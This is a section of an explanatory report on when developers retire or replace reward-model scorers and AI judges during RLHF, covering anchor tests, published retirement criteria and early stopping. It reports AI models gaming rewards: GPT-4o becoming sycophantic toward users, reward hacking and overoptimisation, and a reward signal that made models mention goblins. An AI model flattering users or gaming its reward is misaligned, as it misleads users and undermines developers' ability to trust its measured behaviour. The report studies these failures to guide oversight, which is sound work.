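High disagreement and a bad anchor result together suggest that some scorers are worse than others, so the developer should test each one on the same 200 pairs. Suppose three of them are right on 77 to 80% of pairs and the fourth on 48%. The standard error is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap. The developer can then rescore a fixed anchor set to see whether the fourth scorer has changed. If it has, they can restore the old version, but if it hasn't, they should retire it. The other three need another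 check on new pairs, because they were chosen partly for their results on the first 200. If all four do badly, they need retraining.

When the scorers agree but the labels contradict them, reweighting won't help, because all four make the same mistakes. The developer should pause training and use a second anchor to check whether the labels are wrong. If the labels are correct, the scorers need retraining on labelled responses from the current policy. Wolf and colleagues found that such retraining reduced overoptimisation over successive rounds.

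The labels used to test the scorers have to come from outside the ensemble. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a verifier that learned only from its own majority votes, so its errors could build up until it marked every answer correct. If retrained scorers fail again on new labels, retiring them is sensible, but no study establishes how many failures to allow first.

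OpenAI faced a similar conflict in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o too eager to please its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update's changes, including a reward signal based on user feedback, together weakened the main reward signal. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. But OpenAI's expert testers had sensed a problem, as the newsletter Interconnects points out. The favourable measurements were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed, and the testers' impressions deserved more weight.

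### Published criteria for retirement

Most published rules cover replacing or rechecking a judge, not retiring a reward model. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for documenting judges, asks developers how they plan to maintain or retire an evaluation that changes over time, but leaves the criterion to them. *Position* (2026) proposes giving every evaluation score an expiry date. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends setting a minimum agreement with human labels in advance, such as a correlation of 0.7, and rechecking agreement after every model update.

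*ROSE* (2026), a judge-based metric for database queries written by language models, has a more definite rule. Its developers replace the underlying model only if a candidate does better on four measures of agreement with experts: accuracy, Cohen's kappa, F1 and the Matthews correlation. Old scores stay labeled with the version that produced them. But the rule sets no minimum improvement, so a small difference due to chance could trigger a replacement. The rule would also keep a judge that had become unreliable if no candidate was better.

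The release of a newer version of a judge model is not by itself a good reason to switch. Yang and colleagues compared successive MiniMax releases nine times and found no significant change in judging accuracy in any comparison.

No criterion for retiring a scorer appears to have been tested. Zhang and Yang tested whether their checks gave a suitable diagnosis, but not whether following all the recommended actions led to better results. The closest test of an automatic rule is in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, which stopped real training runs when its detector found reward hacking. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies to be substantially better than those trained with the same reward model without early stopping. However, this rule ends the run rather than retiring the scorer, and its detector doesn't use disagreement. A direct test would fix a retirement criterion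 in advance, apply it in some training runs but not others, and compare the final policies using labels that weren't used to decide when to retire the scorer.

Developers sometimes retire a reward signal after finding a specific fault. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that when OpenAI investigated why its models mentioned goblins and gremlins so often, it compared training outputs that contained such words with outputs that didn't, and found one reward signal that favoured outputs mentioning the creatures. OpenAI then removed the signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company found the cause, and early testers noticed the same habit, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.
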